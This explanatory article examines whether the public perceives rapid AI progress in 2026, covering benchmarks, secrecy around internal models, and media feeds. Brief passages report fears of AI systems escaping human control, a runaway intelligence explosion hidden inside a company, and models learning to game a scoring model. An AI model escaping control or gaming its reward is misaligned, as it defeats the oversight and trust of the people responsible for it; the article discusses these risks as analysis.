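# Public awareness of rapid AI progress and the effect of generated media feeds

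## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

Public awareness of artificial intelligence (AI) means how much people outside the field know about which AI systems exist, what they can do, how fast they are changing and what harm they might cause. It became a practical matter in late 2022, when chatbots such as ChatGPT began to reach hundreds of millions of people. Companies decide what to build and legislators decide what to restrict partly based on what voters, workers and customers ask for. Some people who work on AI doubt that the public has noticed enough to ask for much.

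Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Import AI 438*, a December 2025 issue of his newsletter, that most AI progress stays hidden from people who only scroll past AI content or ask a chatbot household questions. By July 2026 the idea had become a news story. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* described a class divide between heavy users, for whom AI feels like a revolution, and the average person, for whom it is "a smarter search bar". A related argument is that the AI-generated text, pictures and video now on social platforms make the larger change harder to see. Someone who scrolls past a hundred silly AI videos may conclude that AI is for making silly videos.

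The claim is that AI could change the world quickly while most people pay attention to other things, and that they would then fail to protect themselves against its dangers.

### Four steps

The claim has four parts, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

1. AI is advancing fast.
2. Most people do not perceive this.
3. Generated media add to the problem.
4. A public that does not perceive the advance fails to respond to the risks.

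Each step of the claim could be true or false independently of the others. AI could be advancing fast with the public fully aware of it. Or the public could be unaware because most people miss most of what happens in technical fields, in which case removing every AI video from the internet would change nothing. The step about generated media holds only if people would understand AI better without it. Showing that the material is plentiful or bad does not establish this. Generated media could even improve public understanding, since a convincing fake video also demonstrates what AI can do.

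"Respond" in the last step covers voting, writing to legislators, joining a campaign, refusing a product, or taking precautions against a cloned voice on the phone. The step fails if people do these things without understanding the technology, for instance because they distrust the companies or dislike a nearby data center. People may also understand a danger and still do nothing about it. In that case, something other than ignorance would be holding the public back, and better information would not help much.

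How many of the steps matter depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. "Most people don't know what is happening in AI" needs only the first two. The larger worry, that feeds full of generated media will leave the public unprepared, needs all four, and confidence in a chain drops faster than confidence in its links. A person who is 80% sure of each step, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure of the whole. (They are probably not quite independent. The faster AI moves, the harder it is to keep up with.)

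### The pace of progress in 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. OpenAI uses the term in roughly this way in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), which presents Astra as "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". Some frontier models are sold to the public. Astra comes with a subscription of $20 a month, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Others are restricted. Axios reported that in July Anthropic was still limiting its Mythos model to a small number of trusted organizations. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. Which models count as frontier changes quickly, and one that qualifies in March can be well behind by November.

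ARC-AGI-3 scores show how far public awareness can fall behind AI progress. The test consists of small game-like puzzles without instructions. A player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply what they learned to harder levels. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, it reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI (ARC Prize, 2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stood at 30.2% on the official setup and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results relayed by Mowshowitz.

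Those are scores on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. A second setup, adapted to each company's tools, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows long. On that setup, the September model scored 99.9% and the November model scored 100%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the perfect score. The same model in the same month could therefore score a little over 60% or nearly 100% depending on the setup, so a headline that omits the setup leaves out important information. The puzzles also have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real-world tasks lack. ARC Prize cautioned that clearing the test does not prove artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently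 as a human can.

Mathematics gives a second measure. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch announcement, reports 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best models solved only a few of its problems. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers open since 1859. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions in passing that the proof came via Anthropic's Claude and was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and leaves the details for the following week. The post is mainly about OpenAI's safety documentation, which classes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI.

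Progress looks uneven up close, though. TecStudio relayed complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped during long jobs to ask strange questions and repeated steps in loops. It scored 53 on one index of coding ability, the same as its predecessor. A person could use the newest model every day that November and honestly report that little had changed.

### Four grades of awareness

Whether the public "perceives" any of this depends on what perceiving means. Four things commonly go under the name of awareness:

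- Name awareness is having heard of AI or of an AI product.
- Capability knowledge is knowing roughly what current AI systems can do.
- Expectation of progress is what a person thinks AI will be able to do, and by when.
- Risk awareness is knowing which serious harms from AI researchers think possible, and why they think so.

Ruth, a hypothetical receptionist at a dental practice in December 2026, has heard of ChatGPT and uses it most weeks, usually to soften a letter to a patient who owes money. She also reads the AI summaries at the top of her search results, though she doesn't always notice that they are AI summaries. A pollster would count her as aware of AI.

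A woman who tried an AI model properly in 2024 says that it writes nicely and gets things wrong, which was a fair description then. She doesn't know that a model can now work through an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need, or that the Riemann hypothesis now has a proof made with AI. The progress she expects is better phone menus. She worries, reasonably, about faked photographs and her nephew's homework. But she has never come across the argument that a model might help a stranger attack a hospital's network, or that a company could lose control of a system it had built. If she saw the second idea in a film, she couldn't say why anybody serious believes it.

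The perception gap is the difference between what AI systems can do and what the public believes they can do. Ruth's gap has widened since 2024 because the systems have improved and her beliefs about them have not changed. The gap can also come from overestimating AI, as when someone trusts a chatbot's every answer about a drug dose.

A person can have one of these grades of awareness without the others. A programmer who works with Claude all day may know its abilities in detail but never have thought about the risks, while Ruth's neighbor may be sure that AI will end the world but know nothing about last month's developments. Even specialists find it hard to anticipate progress. Before launch, ARC Prize guessed that AI would continue to need more moves than people to solve its puzzles. Within six months, GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, was using fewer moves than the typical human player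 on 96% of the levels. Salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds relative to others, is also separate from knowledge, so Ruth could learn everything in the paragraphs above and still think mostly about her rent.

### Generated media and feeds

Generated media are text, images, audio or video that an AI model made. They include chatbot answers and the summaries above search results, as well as fake photographs and synthetic songs. Some of this material is careful work. AI slop is the low-effort part, which people produce in bulk to get views.

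A feed is a stream of items that a platform's software selects and orders for each user, usually to hold attention. Feeds can contain generated media, but they also contain items no model made, such as a cousin's holiday photograph, and some generated media, such as a chatbot's answer to a travel question, appears in no feed. If feeds do hide AI progress, they might do so with or without generated material, and it takes some care to tell whether the feed or the generated material is responsible.

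Platforms differ in how they rank items and keep many of the details to themselves, but the usual method goes like this. When Ruth opens the app, software gathers some hundreds or thousands of candidate items: posts from accounts she follows, and posts that held people whose past behavior resembles hers. A statistical model then estimates, for each item, how likely she is to watch to the end, to press "like", to share it, and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and sorts the items by their totals. A simple version would be:

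score = 1 × P(watches to the end) + 2 × P(likes) + 10 × P(shares)

Suppose there are two candidates, with made-up numbers. One is an AI-generated clip of a dog driving a bus, with estimates of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.03, so its score is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30, or 1.10. The other is a news report about a model's result in mathematics, with estimates of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01, which give a score of 0.22. The clip goes to the top of Ruth's feed, and the news report goes so far down that she will probably never scroll to it. Her behavior then becomes data for tomorrow's estimates, so if she watches the clip to the end, she will see more like it.

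That formula doesn't measure whether an item is true, important or made by a machine. A company can add terms that do, for instance by lowering the scores of posts that fact-checkers have rejected, and companies do adjust their rankings. The estimates also differ from user to user. For someone who reads about AI every evening, the news report might outscore the dog by a wide margin, so two people on the same platform can get quite different impressions of how much is happening in AI.

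### What each kind of evidence can show

People use several kinds of evidence to argue about the four steps, and they disagree partly because they sometimes use one kind to answer a question that requires another.

An argument, such as Clark's essay or the arithmetic about the dog, explains how something could happen. The arithmetic would be just as valid if people like Ruth loved news about mathematics, so somebody has to measure the probabilities.

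Surveys record what people report knowing or believing at one date. They are the most direct evidence of whether the public perceives the advance, provided the question matches the grade of awareness at issue. "Have you heard of ChatGPT?" tests only name awareness. Survey results on this subject also go out of date quickly. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.26% to 62.7% between March and September 2026, so a survey about AI's abilities conducted in March and published in September would have reported answers given before that rise. A single survey also cannot show why people believe what they do. If heavy users of video apps know less about AI, the apps may be the cause, or people with little interest in AI may prefer the apps.

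An audit measures exposure. Researchers open new accounts, or collect what real users saw, and count how much of the content was machine-generated. The count is only as good as their method of recognizing generated items. New accounts also have no history for the software to work from, so the feed may show them a different mix from the one Ruth sees. An audit doesn't measure how people react to what they see. Ruth may have scrolled past the dog without a thought, taken it for real, or wondered for the first time what else these systems can do.

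To find out how generated media affects people, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns them to see either generated media or something else, then compares what the two groups know or believe afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of the material. Such experiments are usually less realistic than everyday use. Watching selected clips for twenty minutes is very different from using a phone every evening for three years, so a study could miss a slow effect entirely.

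The last step, about responding to risks, is the hardest to study in this way because researchers can't assign one country a well-informed public and another an ignorant one. They have to rely on events instead, such as an accident, a public warning from an insider, or an election in which AI is an issue. These events show what people do when something is at stake, which no questionnaire can, but each happens only once and while much else is going on. For example, voters who punish a candidate for taking money from AI companies may understand the risks of AI or may just be angry about their electricity bills.

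## Arguments that AI progress is hard to see from outside the field

People can learn what AI can do by using it, hearing about it, or noticing its effects on work and daily life. Those who think the public is missing AI's progress have given reasons why each of these might fail.

### Seeing it first-hand

Clark wrote his essay, "Silent Sirens, Flashing For Us All", during a spell away from AI, with a newborn and a toddler at home. In his town he saw no drones, self-driving cars or sidewalk robots. When he scrolled through social media at night, he saw an occasional synthetic image, but mostly the usual people, memes and news. Once, while his family was asleep, he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to simulate predators and prey in a virtual world. It finished in about five minutes, whereas a similar program had taken him several weeks a decade earlier, when he was teaching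 himself to code. He spent hours adding to the new simulation.

Clark concluded that seeing this kind of progress takes curiosity, affordable access to a strong model, the ability to turn curiosity into a task the model can do, and free time. He calls this a funnel that narrows a lot. Even if half of all people met each requirement independently, only one in 16 would meet all four. The real share would be somewhat higher, since curious people are more likely to make time.

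ChatGPT's subscriber numbers give a rough idea of how few people use AI beyond the free version. In July 2026 Axios put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and its paying subscribers at more than 50 million, or about one in 18. Fewer still run coding agents, which write and test software for long stretches with little supervision. Axios called this group "a fraction of that fraction" but gave no number. As a hypothetical example, if a tenth of subscribers ran coding agents, that would be about 5 million people, or one in 180 ChatGPT users.

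These figures leave out people who pay for Claude or Gemini, or whose employers pay. A subscription also doesn't prove that someone has seen much of what AI can do, and a patient person with a free account may be astonished by it. Price can't explain most of the gap in rich countries, where $20 a month buys access to a frontier model. Axios noted that most people don't know what to do with frontier AI even where it is free, which fits Clark's point about turning curiosity into tasks. Practice seems to help. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported in March that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, though people who succeed early are also more likely to stay long enough to become experienced.

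Still, most people know roughly what a nuclear weapon does without having operated one. Clark's funnel explains why few people have first-hand experience of frontier AI. For them to be ignorant of it as well, they must also fail to hear about it, or not believe what they hear. (Clark has a commercial interest here too, since his company sells the tool that amazed him.)

### Old models and checkable tasks

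Trying AI can also leave a person with the wrong impression. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, posted on X about a growing gap in people's understanding of what AI can do. According to Axios' summary of the post, many people base their view on a single session with ChatGPT's free tier.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave the example of ChatGPT's voice mode, which at the time ran on a much older and weaker model than the one that answered typed questions from paying users. It gave April 2024 as the date its knowledge ended. Most people would expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the best one, so someone who found it dim was judging two-year-old technology without knowing it. Clips of the voice mode failing easy questions also circulated on Instagram. In a passage Willison quotes, Karpathy pointed out that during the same period OpenAI's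 top paid coding system could spend an hour reorganizing an entire body of code, or find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

Karpathy's other explanation is about how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and software adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug, and two attempts pass a set of automatic tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, then strengthens or weakens whatever the model did in proportion to those numbers. The tests cost very little to run and need no human judgment, so a company can repeat the process on enormous numbers of problems. Much the same process works for mathematics when a computer can check the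 answer or the proof.

No check this easy and reliable exists for Ruth's letter to the patient who owes money. Someone would have to read eight drafts and pick the most tactful, and a colleague might pick a different one. A company can have a second model score the drafts, but the first model then learns to produce whatever scores well, and the scores may be a poor measure of quality. Karpathy added that coding and similar work is worth more to business customers, so the largest part of a company's team works on improving it.

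Ruth could switch to the newest model and see only slightly better letters. She would be right about AI as a letter-writer, but wrong to assume that its programming and mathematics had improved just as slowly. Programmers can make the opposite mistake and assume that what happened to their own work is about to happen everywhere.

### What reached the news

Garrison Lovely made an early version of this argument in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (TIME, January 2025), arguing that AI had improved most at things few people do. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions, and by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 was outscoring human specialists. On a test of fixing real problems in published software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Most TIME readers do neither graduate-level science nor software repair, and the chatbots they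 encountered couldn't count the letters in "strawberry".

Lovely also blamed the news. OpenAI announced o3, the model behind the 72%, on December 20, 2024. Many mainstream sites didn't mention it in the following weeks, and around the same date the *Wall Street Journal*, *WIRED* and the *New York Times* ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. Lovely didn't count articles, so this evidence is impressionistic, and a product announcement five days before Christmas would have trouble getting attention in any field. But another plausible reason for the lack of coverage is that a test score is hard to turn into a story for people who have never heard of the test. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), Lovely called the progress "increasingly illegible" and wrote that people who don't follow the industry closely can hardly tell what the scores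 mean.

Following AI progress closely didn't always help either. Lovely, who was writing a book about the race to build superintelligent AI, admitted in the same post that he had been wrong in June 2024, when he saw only marginal improvement since GPT-4. He also erred in the other direction, citing a paper that reported researchers with AI help discovered 44% more materials as evidence that AI was speeding up science. MIT later called for the paper's withdrawal, and TIME removed the reference.

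He feared that politicians and the public would ignore progress they couldn't see for themselves. He wrote that many people in AI expected the US government to act only after a "warning shot", meaning a frightening demonstration or an actual disaster. In his worst case, a system permanently escapes human control without any such warning, or after one that nobody heeded.

### Models and evidence that stay inside companies

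Journalists can't explain progress that companies conceal, and the mildest form of concealment is restricting who can use a model. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected partners, and Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Both models were publicly known, but almost nobody could try Mythos, so most people had to rely on what Anthropic and a few partners said about it.

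Internal deployment also hides progress from outsiders, and an investigation in autumn 2026 gave some idea of how much. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to work inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. Their report of November 5 estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

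The public couldn't use the models behind the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a person looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but that argument no longer works once the internal models are included.

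The delay between training a model and releasing it hides more progress when progress is faster. A model that finished training in July and was still unreleased in November left the public four months behind. By METR's central estimate, AI progressed about as much in those four months as it would have in eight at the earlier pace.

However, secrecy hid less of the acceleration itself from outsiders than one might guess. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times in its documentation for a small model, Haiku 5.5. METR's comparable figure, which counted newer unreleased models, was 1.9. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found the report surprising, because people at the companies had been saying much the same thing loudly. Yet even some people who follow AI for a living had expected less. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt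 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The evidence behind the report was much harder to access. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of what METR considered most useful to its conclusions. Infobae noted that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the risks worse. If he is right, publishing some of the information the public needs to judge the danger would increase it. But he works for the company under review. METR also found that Anthropic's public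 risk report in August understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

The report came out in the week of the US midterm elections, a bad time to get attention, although news sites in Utah, India and Argentina covered it. Mother Jones quoted one skeptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and critics who doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

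Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, has made the most alarming version of the secrecy argument. In a post reported in Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026), he wrote that a company could go through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace, or lose control of its systems, without the public ever knowing. He was describing a possibility, and METR's researchers found that in October people at Anthropic still used the models mainly as assistants.

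Insiders may also know less than outsiders imagine. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* concludes that employees may hear about some capabilities early, but that there is plenty they don't know and much that is public anyway. ChatGPT's success surprised even people who had worked on it, and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most employees of American AI companies seem to have expected. Insiders' impressions of progress can also be higher than measured estimates. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated a factor of about 2 for the company's overall progress. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and warned that its own index might overstate real improvement because it covers tasks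 that are easy to check.

### How far the public lags in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), takes this kind of secrecy much further. In January 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain decides not to release its model Agent-2. The only people who know what it can do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and many Chinese spies.

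OpenBrain builds the next model, Agent-3, in March and sells a smaller version to the public in July. Agent-4 arrives in September, and the public learns of it in October, when somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. By the calendar the public is catching up, since the delay falls from about four months to one. But research speeds up faster than the delay shrinks. When Agent-3 appears, OpenBrain's algorithms are improving at 4 times the ordinary human rate, so a four-month delay hides at least 16 months of ordinary progress. With Agent-4 the rate is about 50 times, and one month hides roughly four years of it. (These multiples apply only to better algorithms, which the scenario treats as about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power.)

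Secrecy only partly explains why people in the story fall behind. In May 2027, most academics, politicians, officials and journalists still underestimate the pace of AI progress, partly because few of them have access to the newest systems and partly because the truth sounds like science fiction. After the July release, everyone knows that something big is happening, but they don't agree on what it is.

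*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a follow-up to the group's AI 2027 scenario, defends a forecast that only 4% of people would name AI as the most important problem in Gallup's poll in 2027, even with AI systems that could hack on their own. It gives two reasons, secrecy and the difficulty any subject has in scoring highly on that question. Climate change, which worries many people, had scored 1% the month before. The second reason concerns salience, which disclosure might do little to change.

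Max Harms, one of the critics answered in the post, thought that companies would release models as strong as Agent-3 instead of keeping them in-house, and that the public wouldn't take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models. If he is right on both points, secrecy matters much less than it does in the scenario. So far, OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, while Anthropic kept Models 2, 3 and 4 in-house for at least part of the autumn.

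### "Something Big Is Happening"

People in the field can also tell outsiders about its progress, as Matt Shumer, who runs an AI writing company, tried to do in February 2026 with an essay of about 5,000 words addressed to friends and family. He wrote that he had until then kept his honest account of AI to himself because it "sounds like I've lost my mind" (quoted in SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million*, 2026). Such silence among people who expect great changes would be another reason the public is unaware of AI progress.

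*Something Big Is Happening* (Shumer, 2026) calls the gap between public perception and reality "enormous and dangerous", and says that most people are judging AI by what they tried in 2023 or 2024. Shumer reports that he now describes the software he wants in plain English, leaves for hours, and returns to find it finished, better than he could have made it. The essay's opening, reproduced on the blog ma.tt (2026), compares the present to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas, but the stock market was doing well and stockpiling toilet paper seemed strange. About three weeks later, offices and schools had closed. Shumer thinks AI is at the same early stage of something much bigger than Covid.

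The essay had 20 million views on X within a day and 65 million after two, according to the newsletter post *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* (2026). Ralph Losey (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think*, put the total at more than 80 million within days. A view on X means that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), Om Malik, who started and stopped reading the essay a dozen times, guessed that very few people had read the whole thing.

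Several critics pointed out that Shumer sells AI, though Malik thought the critics were selling something too. Malik also recalled that in 2024 Shumer had promoted Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. Independent researchers couldn't reproduce the results, and Shumer apologized for getting ahead of himself. His record matters more than it would if he had relied on published data, because his evidence was "almost entirely personal", as Pedro Pavón wrote in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* (2026). But his financial interest is a weak reason to dismiss his claim about public perception, because surveys can check it independently.

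Others objected that organizations adopt technology slowly. In *Fact checking AI claims* (2026), Weeks cited PwC figures showing that 56% of companies investing in AI saw no return, 12% got both higher revenue and lower costs, and only 14% of workers used generative AI every day. Pavón listed some of the things that slow adoption, such as regulation, liability and procurement. Slow adoption is a good reason not to expect most office jobs to change within months, but it is weaker evidence that the public understands AI. If anything, it helps explain why people don't notice the progress. The dental practice where Ruth works, for example, looks much as it did in 2024. Some dangers also don't depend on adoption by companies, since a criminal can use AI to try to break into a hospital's network without going through a procurement process.

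Pavón also wrote that nobody had needed a 5,000-word essay to be convinced that COVID was real. M.G. Siegler's *Love It If We Made It* (2026) includes a similar line, "The virus didn't need a Substack", from a reply he had Claude write in his style to an essay about how good AI models had become. The argument works for March 2020 but not for February, when hospitals hadn't yet filled up and people far from the first outbreaks did need somebody to tell them. People also write essays about false alarms, so the existence of an essay is poor evidence either way.

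The comparison with the pandemic is weaker on speed. In many countries early in the pandemic, cases doubled about every three days, so seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, took three weeks. Shumer measured progress by the length of task that an AI system can complete alone, which METR found was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, seven doublings take 28 to 49 months. Siegler thought that AI would change the world more than the pandemic had, but over a much longer time, perhaps more like climate change. He also doubted that what had happened to coding would carry over as smoothly to other work.

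In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) argued that Shumer's essay was harmful. They wrote that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that frightened people press legislators to restrict AI. They also saw a contradiction in Shumer's complaint that very few people were shaping the future, since he had built whole apps from a few sentences that anyone could type. But by Clark's account, few people would think to type them, and doing so gives nobody a say in what AI companies build next.

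### How Clark's forecast turned out

Clark predicted that by the summer of 2026 many people who worked with frontier AI would feel as though they lived in a parallel world. Some users described this even sooner. In April Axios wrote that people using AI at full power were "living in a very different world from everyone else". Karpathy had told a podcast that he spent 16 hours a day directing groups of AI agents. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, called AI adoption "a tale of two cities". These are heavy users' impressions, which is what Clark had forecast. The gap may have been smaller than it felt, because a survey that Anthropic published in October found that its staff and the US public largely agreed about what AI could already do.

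Clark expected the difference to show up in an "AI economy" that moved much faster than everything around it and made great fortunes. METR's figures fit his expectation about speed, at least for one company's models. Axios judged in July that investors, technology giants and power users were capturing the clearest gains, and KSL reported that by November Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market debut ever. Clark also imagined agents trading with one another on websites meant only for machines, but the power users in Axios' stories used agents for more ordinary work, such as writing software and automating their own tasks.

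Clark's least accurate prediction was that people would notice little of this. He thought the change would feel "ghostly", with data centers and odd billboards among its few physical traces, but the data centers turned out to be conspicuous. By April communities were protesting against them, and a legislator in Indianapolis said that someone had fired shots at his home and left a note demanding no more data centers. Police had also arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Alongside power users and doubters, Axios described a third camp, "resisters", who understand AI, think they know where it is going and want no part of it. They have no obvious place in Clark's funnel. People with no curiosity about chatbots can learn from a construction site or an electricity bill that something large is under way, but they wouldn't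 learn from either that a model can now get into a computer network on its own.

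## Arguments that generated media would hide or distort the change

Secrecy, outdated chatbots and obscure test scores would hide AI progress even without generated media. People who blame generated media often conflate three other mechanisms. The first is displacement, in which entertainment becomes so cheap and so well suited to each viewer that people spend less time on news. The second is doubt, in which fakes become so common that true evidence stops persuading people. The third is direction, in which whoever runs a feed or a model uses it to steer what people believe. These mechanisms can occur separately. A viewer could spend every evening watching generated videos without coming to believe anything false, and someone who reads two newspapers a day could still dismiss a genuine video as a fake.

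### Displacement

*The Future Is Weird*, an unfinished essay on near.blog by a San Francisco entrepreneur, makes an extreme version of the displacement argument. The author mostly agrees with friends in the AI industry about what the technology will do, but thinks they wrongly expect people to stay the same while the technology changes. The essay argues that people spend more and more of their time on digital content, and that the content that wins their attention has less and less to do with reality. It also argues that people lose touch with reality themselves, because they come to resemble whatever they spend time with. The ideal content differs from person to person, so each viewer ends up in a separate walled garden. In this account, what most people think is "happening" in the world drifts further from reality until it is "100% artificial". The author thought this had already begun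 and would speed up a lot between 2025 and 2030.

The essay's strongest evidence is on how much time people spend online. People were spending over 7 billion hours a month in Roblox, an online gaming platform, and young Americans were spending about seven hours a day on their phones. Roblox had more monthly users than the United States has people, so the average user spent at most about 20 hours a month there, or 40 minutes a day. The evidence on content is weaker because it comes from a single session, recorded by an author who was arguing a case. The author opened YouTube's short-video feed without an account and found that more than half of the suggested videos showed young women in a sexually suggestive way. To argue that content shapes character, the essay relies on the saying that you become the average of the five people you spend the most time with.

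The author expects that no cause will unite people in future, except possibly war, existential risk, or wireheading (direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centers). Many people who worry about AI consider it an existential risk, so even this forecast leaves room for the public to notice it.

Researchers have studied more modest versions of the idea for decades. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis, which holds that as the media cover a subject more heavily, people of higher social status learn about it faster than others, so the gap in knowledge between them grows. On this account, everyone can learn something, but the better educated learn faster because they read more easily, already know something about the subject, and have more acquaintances who talk about it. In 1970 they were also the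 main readers of the newspapers and magazines that carried most science news.

One of their examples is the moon landing. Pollsters asked Americans four times between 1949 and 1965 whether anyone would reach the moon, usually within the next 20 years. The share who thought so rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but reached 38% among people with only a grade-school education. Even after Sputnik and the first manned flights, most of the least educated group didn't expect a landing that was four years away. The polls don't show that news coverage caused the difference, since nobody measured what the respondents had read, and the college-educated group was also younger in 1965 than in 1949.

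In the same paper, Tichenor and colleagues used a 1959 newspaper strike to study the effect of losing a local newspaper. After a week without one, college-educated people in the strike community averaged 0.44 more correct answers than high-school graduates on an 11-question test of current events. In a nearby community that still had its newspaper, the difference was 1.08. The researchers treated the result as tentative because the two communities differed in other ways and nobody had tested their residents before the strike. If the hypothesis is right, more coverage of AI could widen the knowledge gap between Ruth and a programmer even while Ruth learns from it.

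Markus Prior, a political scientist at Princeton, focused on people's tastes rather than their education. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American television networks all showed news at dinner time and late in the evening. Many people who wanted entertainment watched it anyway, because they preferred it to switching off, and learned some politics that way. Cable television and the internet gave them something else to watch. On this account, someone like Ruth in 1975 might have heard about a famous mathematical proof while waiting for a comedy to start.

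To test this, Prior (2005), in *News vs. Entertainment*, surveyed 2,358 Americans in 2002 and reinterviewed 1,650 of them a year later. He asked them to rank ten kinds of television program, then scored each person from 0, for someone whose favorite was news, to 5, for someone who disliked it. Half scored 4, which meant that they neither disliked news nor put it in their top four. He then estimated how each step away from news affected political knowledge in the second interview, allowing for what people had known in the first, as well as for education, age and income:

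effect of one step = 0.03 − 0.23 × (has cable) − 0.22 × (has internet)

Each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For someone with neither, each step away from news made almost no difference to the test score. For someone with both, each step lowered the score by 0.42 points, so all five steps lowered it by 2.1 points. Predicted scores were between 7.5 and 10.5. Prior puts the 2.1-point difference at about 27%, three times the difference between the most and least educated people in the survey.

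Voting followed a similar pattern. Among people who ranked news in their top three, access to both cable and the internet was associated with a rise in the chance of voting from about 65% to 82%. Among those who were indifferent to news or disliked it, the same access was associated with a fall from about 69% to 64%. In a newspaper article, *So much news, so few fans* (2007), Prior wrote that entertainment fans were in little danger of being won over by partisan commentators because they didn't know who the commentators were. He later argued in *Conditions for Political Accountability in a High-Choice Media Environment* (2014) that this may not ruin democracy, since a fairly small group of well-informed citizens can sometimes be enough to hold politicians to account.

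The evidence for a widening gap is weaker outside this survey. In older American surveys from 1996 and 2000, Prior again found the cable effect on knowledge but no internet effect. *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps* (Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, 2021) examined 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015, while internet use there rose from 7% of people to more than 80%. In most of them, inequality in political knowledge didn't grow. The paper suggests that people keep to a handful of outlets however many there are, and that friends on social media show them news they weren't looking for. Its data end before TikTok, whose feed depends much less on what friends share. More choice therefore doesn't always widen the gap, but these data can't show what the feeds of 2026 do.

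None of this research is about generated media. Ruth already had more entertainment than she could ever watch before AI made any of it, so it isn't obvious why adding more should matter. If the platform removed the AI-generated dog from her feed, a real dog with nearly as high a score would replace it, and she still wouldn't see the report about mathematics.

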